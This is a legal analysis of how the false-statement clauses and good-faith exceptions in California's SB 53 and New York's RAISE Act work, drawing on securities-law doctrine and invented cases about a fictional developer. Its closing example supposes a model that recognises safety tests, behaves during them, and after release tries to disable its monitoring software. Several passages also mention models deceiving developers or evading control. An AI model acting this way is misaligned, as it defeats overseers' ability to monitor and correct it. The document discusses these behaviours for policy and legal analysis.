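# False-statement rules and good-faith exceptions in California's and New York's frontier AI laws

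## What the California and New York laws require of AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish documents on how they handle the risk of a catastrophe. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements on the subject, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances.

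Both laws list the subjects a developer must write about but largely let the developer decide how far to commit itself on each. Given that discretion, a developer that risks a fine for false safety statements may check its claims more carefully and state them more exactly, or it may word them so loosely that nobody could prove them false. Some critics think the fines are too small to have either effect.

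### Which companies and which risks

The definitions are nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted statute, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that supplied the RAISE Act's present text. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can exceed the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has.

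A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun a training run intending to use that much computing power. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Money from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory with billions in funding and few customers could train a frontier model without being a large frontier developer. A small laboratory inside a big technology company would count as large if it trained one, because its affiliates' revenue is included.

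Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report serious incidents, and refrain from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large frontier developers. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

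Catastrophic risk has a much tighter meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following in that incident:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
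- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude from the definition any risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not contribute materially to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

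A chatbot that harms its users one at a time falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however many users it has. An attack in which a hacker personally steers a model through each step also seems to fall outside it, because the item on cyberattacks requires that no human was meaningfully in charge. The same limits apply to the false-statement clauses. A company that misdescribes how its model treats job applicants or children's data has not made a false statement about catastrophic risk, though it may well have broken some other law.

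### The documents

A company could avoid false statements by making none. Both laws close off that route by requiring four kinds of document.

| Document | Who produces it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review at least yearly; publication of a material change within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | The public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
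| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | A state office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | A state office, in confidence | California: 15 days from discovery. New York: 72 hours. Both: 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The central requirement is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it reviews those decisions and measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, its internal governance, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained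 model, so anyone who steals them has the model). It must address the risk from internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's own oversight. It must also cover technical standards and how the developer keeps the framework up to date.

California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Nobody has yet had to comply with the New York wording, and the statute does not define how much detail is enough, but a framework that satisfies California's law could in principle be not detailed enough for New York's.

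Each transparency report covers a particular model. A smaller developer's report lists the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can keep the full test results private. A developer that used no outside evaluators for a model can comply by disclosing that. A system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a new model, can serve as the report.

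The other two documents are not made public. Developers send the summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. California lets a developer replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the office in writing, while New York requires the office's agreement.

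Incident reports go to the same two offices, and the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. So does a model's use of deception against its own developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would apparently not have to report that its AI system broke into another company's database if nobody was hurt, unless the system had also deceived the developer in that way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says such break-ins have happened and concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

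The public sees only an annual summary of the incident reports, anonymised and aggregated, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The false-statement clauses also cover unpublished statements, which outsiders cannot check. They can compare a company's framework with its transparency reports, but only officials can compare either with what the company told the state in confidence. New York's office must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state attorney general, who brings the penalty cases.

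Developers may also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

### Writing one's own rules

Both statutes require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The developer sets its own maximum level of risk, the tests its models have to pass, and the point at which it must hold a model back, because neither statute specifies them. Failing to follow its own framework is a violation in itself, separate from any false statement about having followed it.

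Suppose one developer promises to run a named set of biological-weapons tests before each release and to withhold any model that scores above a stated level. The attorney general can check whether it kept that promise. If another developer covers the same subjects but promises only "appropriate evaluations" and "proportionate safeguards", it will be far harder to catch it breaking its promise or lying about compliance. A developer can also change its promises without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

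SB 53 gave legal force to something companies were already doing. According to its legislative findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

### From a veto to two similar laws

California legislators first passed a more ambitious bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care on the developers of the largest models and required them to be able to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of academics to advise on what to do instead. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025, and supporters of SB 53 have since used its phrase "trust but verify".

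Ziosi and her co-authors explain the idea as a response to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Under this approach, the state trusts companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. SB 53 provides only limited means of verification. It contains no audit requirement and creates no new power to inspect a developer's tests. The state has the companies' documents, reports from employees whom the act protects from retaliation, and the attorney general's right to sue. A rule against false statements matters a good deal in such a scheme because so much of the evidence comes from the companies.

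Newsom signed SB 53, also Wiener's bill, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The legislature passed its own version in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The 2026 amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions, list of framework subjects and false-statement clause. It also moved the starting date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

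Some of the new text is original to New York. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its major owners, and it must pay a share of the new office's running costs. The office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power, so New York is better equipped to specify by regulation how detailed a framework must be. However, the new article has no equivalent of SB 53's protections for employees who report violations. Illinois has since adopted a similar law.

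### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

By early December 2026 no federal statute, executive order or court ruling had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts the main attempts to override state AI laws, which were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of them a statute. The order, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, the department first went to court when it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI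 law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law the order had singled out. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. No similar suit against the California or New York statute appears to have followed. The White House framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, but the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) notes that it would let states keep enforcing their general laws against fraud.

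Congress could still change these requirements, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The main bill to consider is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). After the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Trahan published an outline that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame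 and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Two of the three speakers at a Washington panel that Keith covered on 2 December doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The full text of the revised bill was still unpublished at the end of November, so it was too early to tell whether the two states' false-statement clauses would count as stricter than the federal rule.

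## What counts as a false or misleading statement

The false-statement clause in each law contains two prohibitions. The first forbids every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its ..." or about how it manages that risk. The second applies only to large frontier developers and forbids such statements about a developer's "implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The operative wording is the same in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and in the amendment that the New York State Senate published. Both prohibitions are subject to the good-faith exception.

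Neither legislature defined "statement", "materially" or "misleading". Courts will probably borrow definitions from consumer law and from securities law, which governs what companies tell investors, because judges in both fields have argued over the same words for decades. New York's new office could define some of the terms by regulation.

### What the statement has to be about

The risk prohibition covers only a developer's statements about "its frontier models". It does not apply when a developer exaggerates the dangers of a rival's model or tells a conference that AI in general is harmless. A developer could violate the prohibition by overstating its own model's dangers, perhaps to make the model sound more powerful, as well as by understating them.

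"Management of catastrophic risk" has no definition either, but in ordinary English it would include testing, safeguards, the security of model weights and the decision to release a model. The compliance prohibition also covers claims that may be hard to tie to any particular danger, such as a claim that the board reviewed the framework in March as the framework required. It does not cover a smaller developer that lies about following its own voluntary safety policy, but the lie may still be a false statement about how the developer manages risk.

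Some commitments in a company's framework may fall outside both prohibitions, because the two laws define a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If the company's document also has a chapter on political manipulation, for example, it is unclear whether a false claim to have followed that chapter would be prohibited.

The clause does not cover every error in a required document. A wrong release date in a transparency report, for example, has nothing to do with catastrophe, though it might mean the developer failed to publish a compliant document, which is a separate violation. New York has a separate rule on false information in the ownership disclosures that large developers must file. That rule has no materiality requirement or good-faith exception.

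### How legislators changed the wording

The two states started from quite different rules.

| Version | Developers covered | Subject of the statement | Knowledge and good faith | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Large developers, defined by spending over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Anything in, or regarding, documents produced under the act's transparency section | Developer must have acted knowingly; no exception | Named |
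| RAISE Act as amended | All frontier developers on risk; large ones also on compliance | Catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models, its management, and compliance with the framework | No knowledge requirement; good-faith exception | Not named |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Large developers, then defined by computing power alone | Catastrophic risk from the developer's foundation models and its management | No knowledge requirement; no exception listed | Not named |
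| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | Same as the amended RAISE Act | Same as the amended RAISE Act | Same as the amended RAISE Act | Not named |

Under the first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the required documents. The attorney general would have had to prove that the company knew its statement was false or misleading. The amendment removed that requirement, so a careless claim can now violate the law even if everyone at the company believed it. The good-faith exception protects an honest mistake only if the statement was also reasonable.

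The amendment also widened the clause's subject matter. The June text covered statements "regarding" a required document, which would have included a chief executive's misdescription of the company's safety protocol in an interview. It arguably would not have covered the same executive lying about the model's dangers without mentioning any required document. The clause now covers statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they relate to a document.

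In other respects New York's rule became narrower. The new wording dropped "omissions" and the strict rule on outright falsehoods. In the June text, "materially" qualified only "misleading", so a knowing lie about a trivial detail would have violated the rule. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* summarises the June provision as a ban on "materially false statements", which is closer to the wording that replaced it. The June clause also covered the whole contents of the documents, including false statements that had no bearing on a catastrophe.

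California's clause began as part of a protection for employees. An analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes an earlier version of the bill, under which an employee could report that a developer had made "false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk". By July 2025 the bill directly prohibited false or misleading statements, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that month. The prohibition covered statements about risk and its management but did not mention compliance with a framework.

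The July bill defined catastrophic risk differently, which affected which false statements the clause covered. It counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, so a developer that falsely denied that its model could help human hackers cause a billion dollars of damage would have been making a statement about catastrophic risk. The enacted definition requires a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, so the same denial may fall outside the clause. The July bill also covered all of a developer's foundation models, even those below the computing threshold.

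By September the bill had both prohibitions and the good-faith exception. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the exception among thirteen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis does not explain what "misleading" or "materially" means, so it would give a court little help in interpreting either word.

### Interviews, posts and confidential filings

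Neither law limits its false-statement clause to particular kinds of communication. By contrast, the redaction rule in the same section applies only when a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section". The penalty provisions also list unlawful statements separately from failures to publish or send a required document. "Statement" is therefore most naturally read to include blog posts, interviews and advertising. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* assumed this and thought a company would be safer saying nothing in interviews or on its website.

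A developer could reply that the clause appears among rules about required documents and should be read with them. The developer could also cite the September committee analysis, which described whistleblowers as reporting "falsehoods or misrepresentations" in frameworks or transparency reports. This is weak support for a limit that isn't in the text. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, although judges may still be reluctant to read a provision that carries fines more broadly than its wording requires.

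Confidential filings fit the text at least as well as interviews do, since the clause doesn't require that the public see a statement. Legislative testimony is a harder case because California law gives statements made in legislative proceedings a broad privilege against civil suits. A court would have to decide whether that privilege blocks an action by the attorney general under the newer statute. An executive's essay on AI policy would also have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a test result in a system card.

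The clause leaves open whose words count as the developer's. A chief executive speaking about the company's models is plainly speaking for it. An engineer posting on a personal account may not be speaking for the company, particularly if it knew nothing of the post. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. If courts apply that test here, an outside evaluator's report would be the evaluator's own statement until the developer repeats or endorses it. If a subsidiary trained the model, its parent's press releases about the subsidiary's safety work might not be statements by the developer, even though the parent's revenue can make the subsidiary a large frontier developer.

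Whether a statement is false can also depend on when it was made, since much of a framework consists of promises. If a developer promises to test every model for six weeks and later tests one for six days, the promise was not necessarily false when the company made it. Breaking it violates the separate duty to follow the framework. To treat the promise itself as a false statement, the attorney general would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep it or already knew it could not. A web page can also describe current practice, such as "we monitor all internal use", and remain online after the practice ends. The laws do not settle whether leaving the page up counts as making the statement again.

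### Half-truths and silence

A statement can be accurate and still mislead because of what it leaves out. In securities law, such a statement is a half-truth, as distinct from a pure omission, in which a company says nothing on a subject. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert. It held that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

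That federal rule expressly mentions omitting facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. The California and New York clauses contain no such language, and New York's legislators removed the word "omissions". A developer could therefore argue that the clauses cover only what companies write or say. This argument is fairly strong when a company stays silent, because both laws forbid false or misleading statements and a silent company has made no statement. But it is weak for half-truths, because "misleading" would add almost nothing to "false" if it did not cover accurate statements that create a wrong impression.

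The committee's September analysis supports the wider reading of "misleading". It cites the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about lung cancer as the kind of conduct the disclosure rules should prevent. It also warns that differences in how much detail developers put in their model cards can give the "false impression" that some models are safer than others. Both passages concern impressions a company can create without stating a falsehood, though neither interprets the clause.

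Omitting information may still break another rule. A large developer's transparency report must summarise its risk assessments and their results, so a report that leaves out the results altogether doesn't comply. But any summary omits something, and developers may also redact sensitive material. A developer that follows the redaction rules has a good defence against a complaint that the redaction was misleading, though the defence is weaker if the remaining text creates an impression that the redacted passage contradicts.

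Opinions can mislead in a similar way. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), another securities case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A company that writes "we believe the safeguards are adequate" implies that someone has checked them. The statement could mislead if nobody has, or if the company's own testers have just concluded the opposite, even if it misreports no fact about the safeguards themselves.

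### When a falsehood is material

The word "materially" excludes trivial mistakes, which almost any long technical document contains. Its usual definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders had to be told before voting on a corporate takeover. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too easy to satisfy. It reasoned that companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia, making the documents less useful for making decisions.

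Under federal securities law, a fact omitted from a proxy statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, disclosing the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. The test is objective, so it does not matter whether any particular shareholder read the document. It also depends on context, so a mistake on one page may be harmless if the reader has the correct figure from somewhere else.

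*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to statements made to people buying and selling shares. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. The talks could have failed, so the Court had to decide when a possible event becomes important. It held that this depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude. A small chance of a merger can matter to investors because a merger changes so much for a company.

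This reasoning also applies well to catastrophic risk, where the probability may be low and the harm enormous. Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 1 per cent chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, so the developer could hardly call the risk immaterial just because the attack was unlikely. The statute already defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a developer may dispute both whether the risk was material and whether its misstatement about the risk was material.

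It is harder to say whose decisions the false statement has to affect. In securities law, the audience is a reasonable investor deciding how to vote or whether to buy or sell. The AI laws specify neither a reader nor a decision. SB 53's findings refer to giving "the government and the public" accurate information and to protecting consumers. Officials might use a system card to decide whether to investigate, a hospital to decide whether to buy the model, and an outside researcher to decide what to test next, but most members of the public have no specific decision to make.

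The choice of reader can determine the outcome. A developer might claim to have tried 500 times to get past a safeguard and failed every time, when it tried only 50 times. Many lay readers would find either number reassuring, but a specialist would see a large difference. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, 50 attempts would miss the flaw about 60 per cent of the time, and 500 would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

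The "total mix" also varies with the reader. If the true figure appears in a technical appendix, a specialist may find it, but an ordinary customer almost certainly won't. The most workable approach would be to consider the statement's intended audience: officials for a confidential filing, specialists and business customers for a system card, and ordinary people for an advertisement. Neither law requires courts to do this. Under both laws, the attorney general could win without proving that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it, by showing that the falsehood would matter to a reasonable reader.

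### Vague praise

Some statements are too vague to be false. Courts use the term "puffery" for general praise or expressions of good intent that no reasonable person would take as a factual claim. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that federal regulators had punished for serious failures in its Medicare business. They claimed that the insurer had misled them, partly through its statements about integrity and its policies for complying with the law. A federal appeals court found those statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on and upheld the dismissal of the suit.

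The AI laws do not mention puffery, but a developer has an obvious way to raise it through the word "materially", since praise that nobody relies on cannot matter much to anybody's decision. A court could hesitate to apply the doctrine in full, because a large developer has to describe how it approaches specific safety subjects, and readers of a framework might fairly expect its sentences to have factual content. Even so, a prosecutor needs some fact to compare a statement with, and "We are committed to responsible development" does not provide one.

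### Four invented statements

Larkfield is a fictional large frontier developer, and its four statements below are invented too.

Larkfield states in its transparency report for a new model that "the model stayed below our danger threshold in all ten runs of our biological-weapons test." The model exceeded the threshold in three of them. This is a false statement about catastrophic risk, and its materiality is easy to show if crossing the threshold would have required stronger safeguards. If Larkfield had instead written that the test contained 412 questions when it contained 410, the statement would be false but almost certainly immaterial. New York's June 2025 text could have reversed both results, depending on what Larkfield knew. An employee's honest copying error about the ten runs would not have violated it if Larkfield did not know of the error, but a lie about the number of questions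 would have.

On a podcast, Larkfield's chief executive says, "We followed our safety framework to the letter." The framework promises outside evaluators four weeks with each model before release, but they had four days with the latest model. The remark is a false statement about compliance if it counts as a statement by the company, which it probably does. Larkfield has also broken the separate duty to follow its framework. If the framework had promised only "appropriate time", both violations would be much harder to prove.

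The third statement appears in a blog post: "Independent experts tested the model and found no way to make it carry out a cyberattack by itself." This is literally true, but it is a half-truth because of what Larkfield leaves out. The experts tested a version with extra restrictions, which Larkfield removed before release, and they had warned that their results might not apply to the public model. Readers will assume that the experts tested something close to the model they can use, and the omitted facts contradict that assumption. Larkfield may respond that the law requires only a summary of its assessments and of the evaluators' involvement. That would be a reasonable defence of a short summary, but not of one that reverses the experts' conclusion.

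Finally, Larkfield might advertise that "safety is at the heart of everything Larkfield builds." Even if the company had just cut its safety team in half, a court would probably treat this as puffery, because there is no agreed measure of how central safety is to a company's work. "Larkfield has the strongest safeguards in the industry" is closer to a factual claim, but it would still be hard to disprove without a common standard for comparing safeguards. If Larkfield writes "our industry-leading safeguards against biological misuse were active from the first day", "industry-leading" is still puffery, but the rest of the sentence is a factual claim that can be checked. If the safeguards were off for the first week, the attorney general could sue over "active from the first day".

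## How the good-faith exception works

A developer that has made a materially false or misleading statement can still avoid a penalty under the good-faith exception, which is a single sentence in each law. California's exception covers a statement that was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", and New York's amendment uses the same words. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. No court appears to have interpreted the exception yet, but judges in each state will probably consider how judges in the other read it.

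### Honest and reasonable

The exception applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Good faith requires, at a minimum, that the speaker believed the statement. It probably also rules out an intention to deceive, since a person can believe every word of a half-truth and still hope that readers will draw a false conclusion from it. Reasonableness depends on whether a sensible developer, knowing what this one knew or should have found out, would have made the same statement.

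| | Reasonable statement | Unreasonable statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest speaker** | Exempt | Not exempt: a careless error |
| **Dishonest speaker** | Not exempt: the speaker disbelieved a claim that the evidence seemed to support | Not exempt: an ordinary lie |

Dishonest but reasonable statements will be rare. A head of safety would make one by publishing a test result as reassurance while privately considering the test worthless, if most specialists would have trusted the test. If the result turns out to be wrong, the fact that specialists would have trusted the test does not excuse publishing the result.

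Honest but careless statements will be much more common. Fraud usually requires proof that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. A company can violate these laws because an honest employee published a figure without the checks that any careful company would have made. That makes the rule closer to negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. California has long applied a similar standard to advertising. Its False Advertising Law covers claims that a business knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading.

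The exception requires the statement to be reasonable, which is slightly different from requiring the belief behind it to be reasonable. Suppose a research team has good grounds for thinking that a model probably cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. "We found no sign of this ability in 60 hours of testing" is a fair report of those grounds. "The model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent" goes beyond what 60 hours of testing could establish, so it may be unreasonable even though the team's belief was reasonable. The circumstances also matter, so a court would probably forgive more in a live answer to a journalist than in a system card that dozens of people had reviewed.

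The exception covers only the false-statement clause. Neither law has a similar exception for failing to publish a compliant document, report an incident or follow the framework. If a scheduling mistake causes a developer to skip a test that its framework requires, and the developer then honestly reports that it ran every test, the exception may excuse the report but not the missed test. The fine for the missed test could still be lower because the mistake was innocent, since both states tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

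### Who has to prove it

Neither law assigns the burden of proof for the exception. Who has the burden could decide close cases, because most of the evidence about what a developer's staff believed is in the developer's own files. Gaps in those files count against the developer if it has the burden, but help it if the attorney general does.

In California, the developer probably has to prove that the exception applies. Section 500 of the state's Evidence Code makes each party prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), the California Supreme Court applied the general rule that whoever claims an exemption from a statute must prove that it applies. The layout of SB 53 fits this rule, since one paragraph states the prohibitions and another exempts some statements from them. Under the ordinary civil standard, the developer would have to show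 that its statement was more likely than not honest and reasonable.

A developer could argue, though weakly, that when legislators wanted it to carry the burden of proof, they said so. Elsewhere in SB 53, once an employee has shown that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. But that standard of proof is unusually high, so legislators would have had to spell it out anyway.

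The committee analysis that the California Legislature considered in September 2025 gives the developer a better argument. Its summary of the bill treats the exception as part of the definition, so that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" an honest and reasonable one. On that reading, the attorney general would have to prove dishonesty or unreasonableness as part of the violation. But elsewhere the analysis describes the change as "exempting" such statements, which is closer to the statute's wording.

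New York is harder to predict because the best-known decisions of its highest court on this point are criminal cases. *People v. Kohut* (1972) distinguished exceptions, which the prosecution must rule out in its charges, from provisos, which the defendant must raise. In *People v. Davis* (2009), the court treated a qualification as a proviso on practical grounds, even though it appeared in the same sentence as the offence. Neither case settles who has to persuade the judge in a civil penalty suit.

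The US Supreme Court decided a closer parallel in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), an age-discrimination case from New York. The federal statute exempted employers' decisions based on "reasonable factors other than age", and the Court made the employer prove that the exemption applied. New York judges do not have to follow *Meacham* when they interpret a state law, but its reasoning would support putting the burden of proof on the developer.

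A developer that has to prove its good faith will need to disclose internal messages and drafts. If it relies on its lawyers' approval of a statement, it may also lose the right to keep their advice confidential.

It is also unclear whose good faith counts. A press officer may honestly repeat a figure that an engineer made up. Courts in securities cases have disagreed about whether to consider only what the speaker knew or also what others in the company knew. The reasonableness condition makes the question less important here, because a company that publishes invented figures without checking them will struggle to show that it acted reasonably.

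### Three comparisons from securities law

Securities law has three well-developed protections for people who misinformed investors. Courts may look to these protections when interpreting the AI laws' good-faith exception.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company is protected if it identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could produce a different result. It is also protected if the investor suing it fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The federal appeals courts that cover California and New York treated these as alternatives in *In re Cutera Securities Litigation* and *Slayton v. American Express*, both decided in 2010, so good warnings can protect a forecast regardless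 of what the speaker believed.

The warnings have to be honest. In *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), another appeals court held that a warning that something might go wrong is not meaningful if the company knows it has already gone wrong. The safe harbor also applies only to private lawsuits, so it does not protect companies from government regulators.

In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on opinions, a supplier of pharmacy services to nursing homes had told investors that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks. Under the decision, an investor who sues over a sincere opinion has to identify the omitted facts that made the opinion misleading. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

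If courts apply *Omnicare* to the AI laws, they will apply it before the good-faith exception. A sincere statement that "we believe the risk is low" would not be false, and if it was not misleading either, the court would not have to decide whether it was reasonable. A careless opinion could then be better protected than a careless statement of fact.

The due-diligence defence in the Securities Act of 1933 is the closest parallel to the AI laws' exception. It applies to the registration statement that a company files before selling securities to the public. If the document contains a false statement, a director or an underwriter (a bank that helps sell the securities) can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation, had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, and did believe it. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected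 this defence from underwriters who had accepted answers from the managers of a bowling-alley builder without checking them against the company's records.

Under the due-diligence defence in securities law, a director who relies on a passage by an accountant or another expert does not have to investigate it, as long as he has no reasonable ground to think it untrue. By analogy, a developer that repeats an outside evaluator's finding might need to do less checking. But the company issuing the securities cannot use this defence, whereas the AI laws give the developer itself a similar one and do not expressly require an investigation.

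| Rule | Test for protection | Who has to prove it | Effect of specific warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith exception | Honest and reasonable statement | Probably the developer | May help to show that the statement was reasonable |
| 1995 safe harbor | Meaningful warnings, or no actual knowledge of falsity | The investor must prove actual knowledge | Can protect a forecast on their own |
| *Omnicare* | Sincere opinion that does not mislead about its basis | The investor must prove that it was insincere or misleading | Help if they reveal weaknesses in the basis |
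| Due diligence | Reasonable investigation, reasonable grounds and actual belief | The defendant | No direct effect |

For forecasts, the 1995 safe harbor offers the most protection and most clearly rewards specific warnings. A developer with the same protection could make an optimistic prediction about its next model and then list specific ways the prediction might prove wrong. Under the AI laws, such a list would be useful evidence that the prediction was reasonable, but it could not protect a developer that did not believe the prediction.

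### Three mistakes at Larkfield

Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, tests whether its new model will try to switch off the software that monitors it. The model never tries in 200 trials, and Larkfield concludes in its transparency report that "the model does not interfere with monitoring". After release, the model repeatedly tries to switch the software off, apparently because it had recognised the trials as tests. Larkfield's statement was false but honest, so whether the exception applies depends on whether the statement was reasonable.

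Larkfield could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model sometimes said it was being tested, and both laws require a framework to address models that get around oversight. Larkfield would have a good defence if it had looked for signs that the model recognised the tests and found none, but a poor one if it never looked or if its logs showed the model speculating about a test. If the report had claimed only that the model "did not interfere with monitoring in 200 trials", that would have been true, and the exception would matter only if the report misled readers about what the trials could show.

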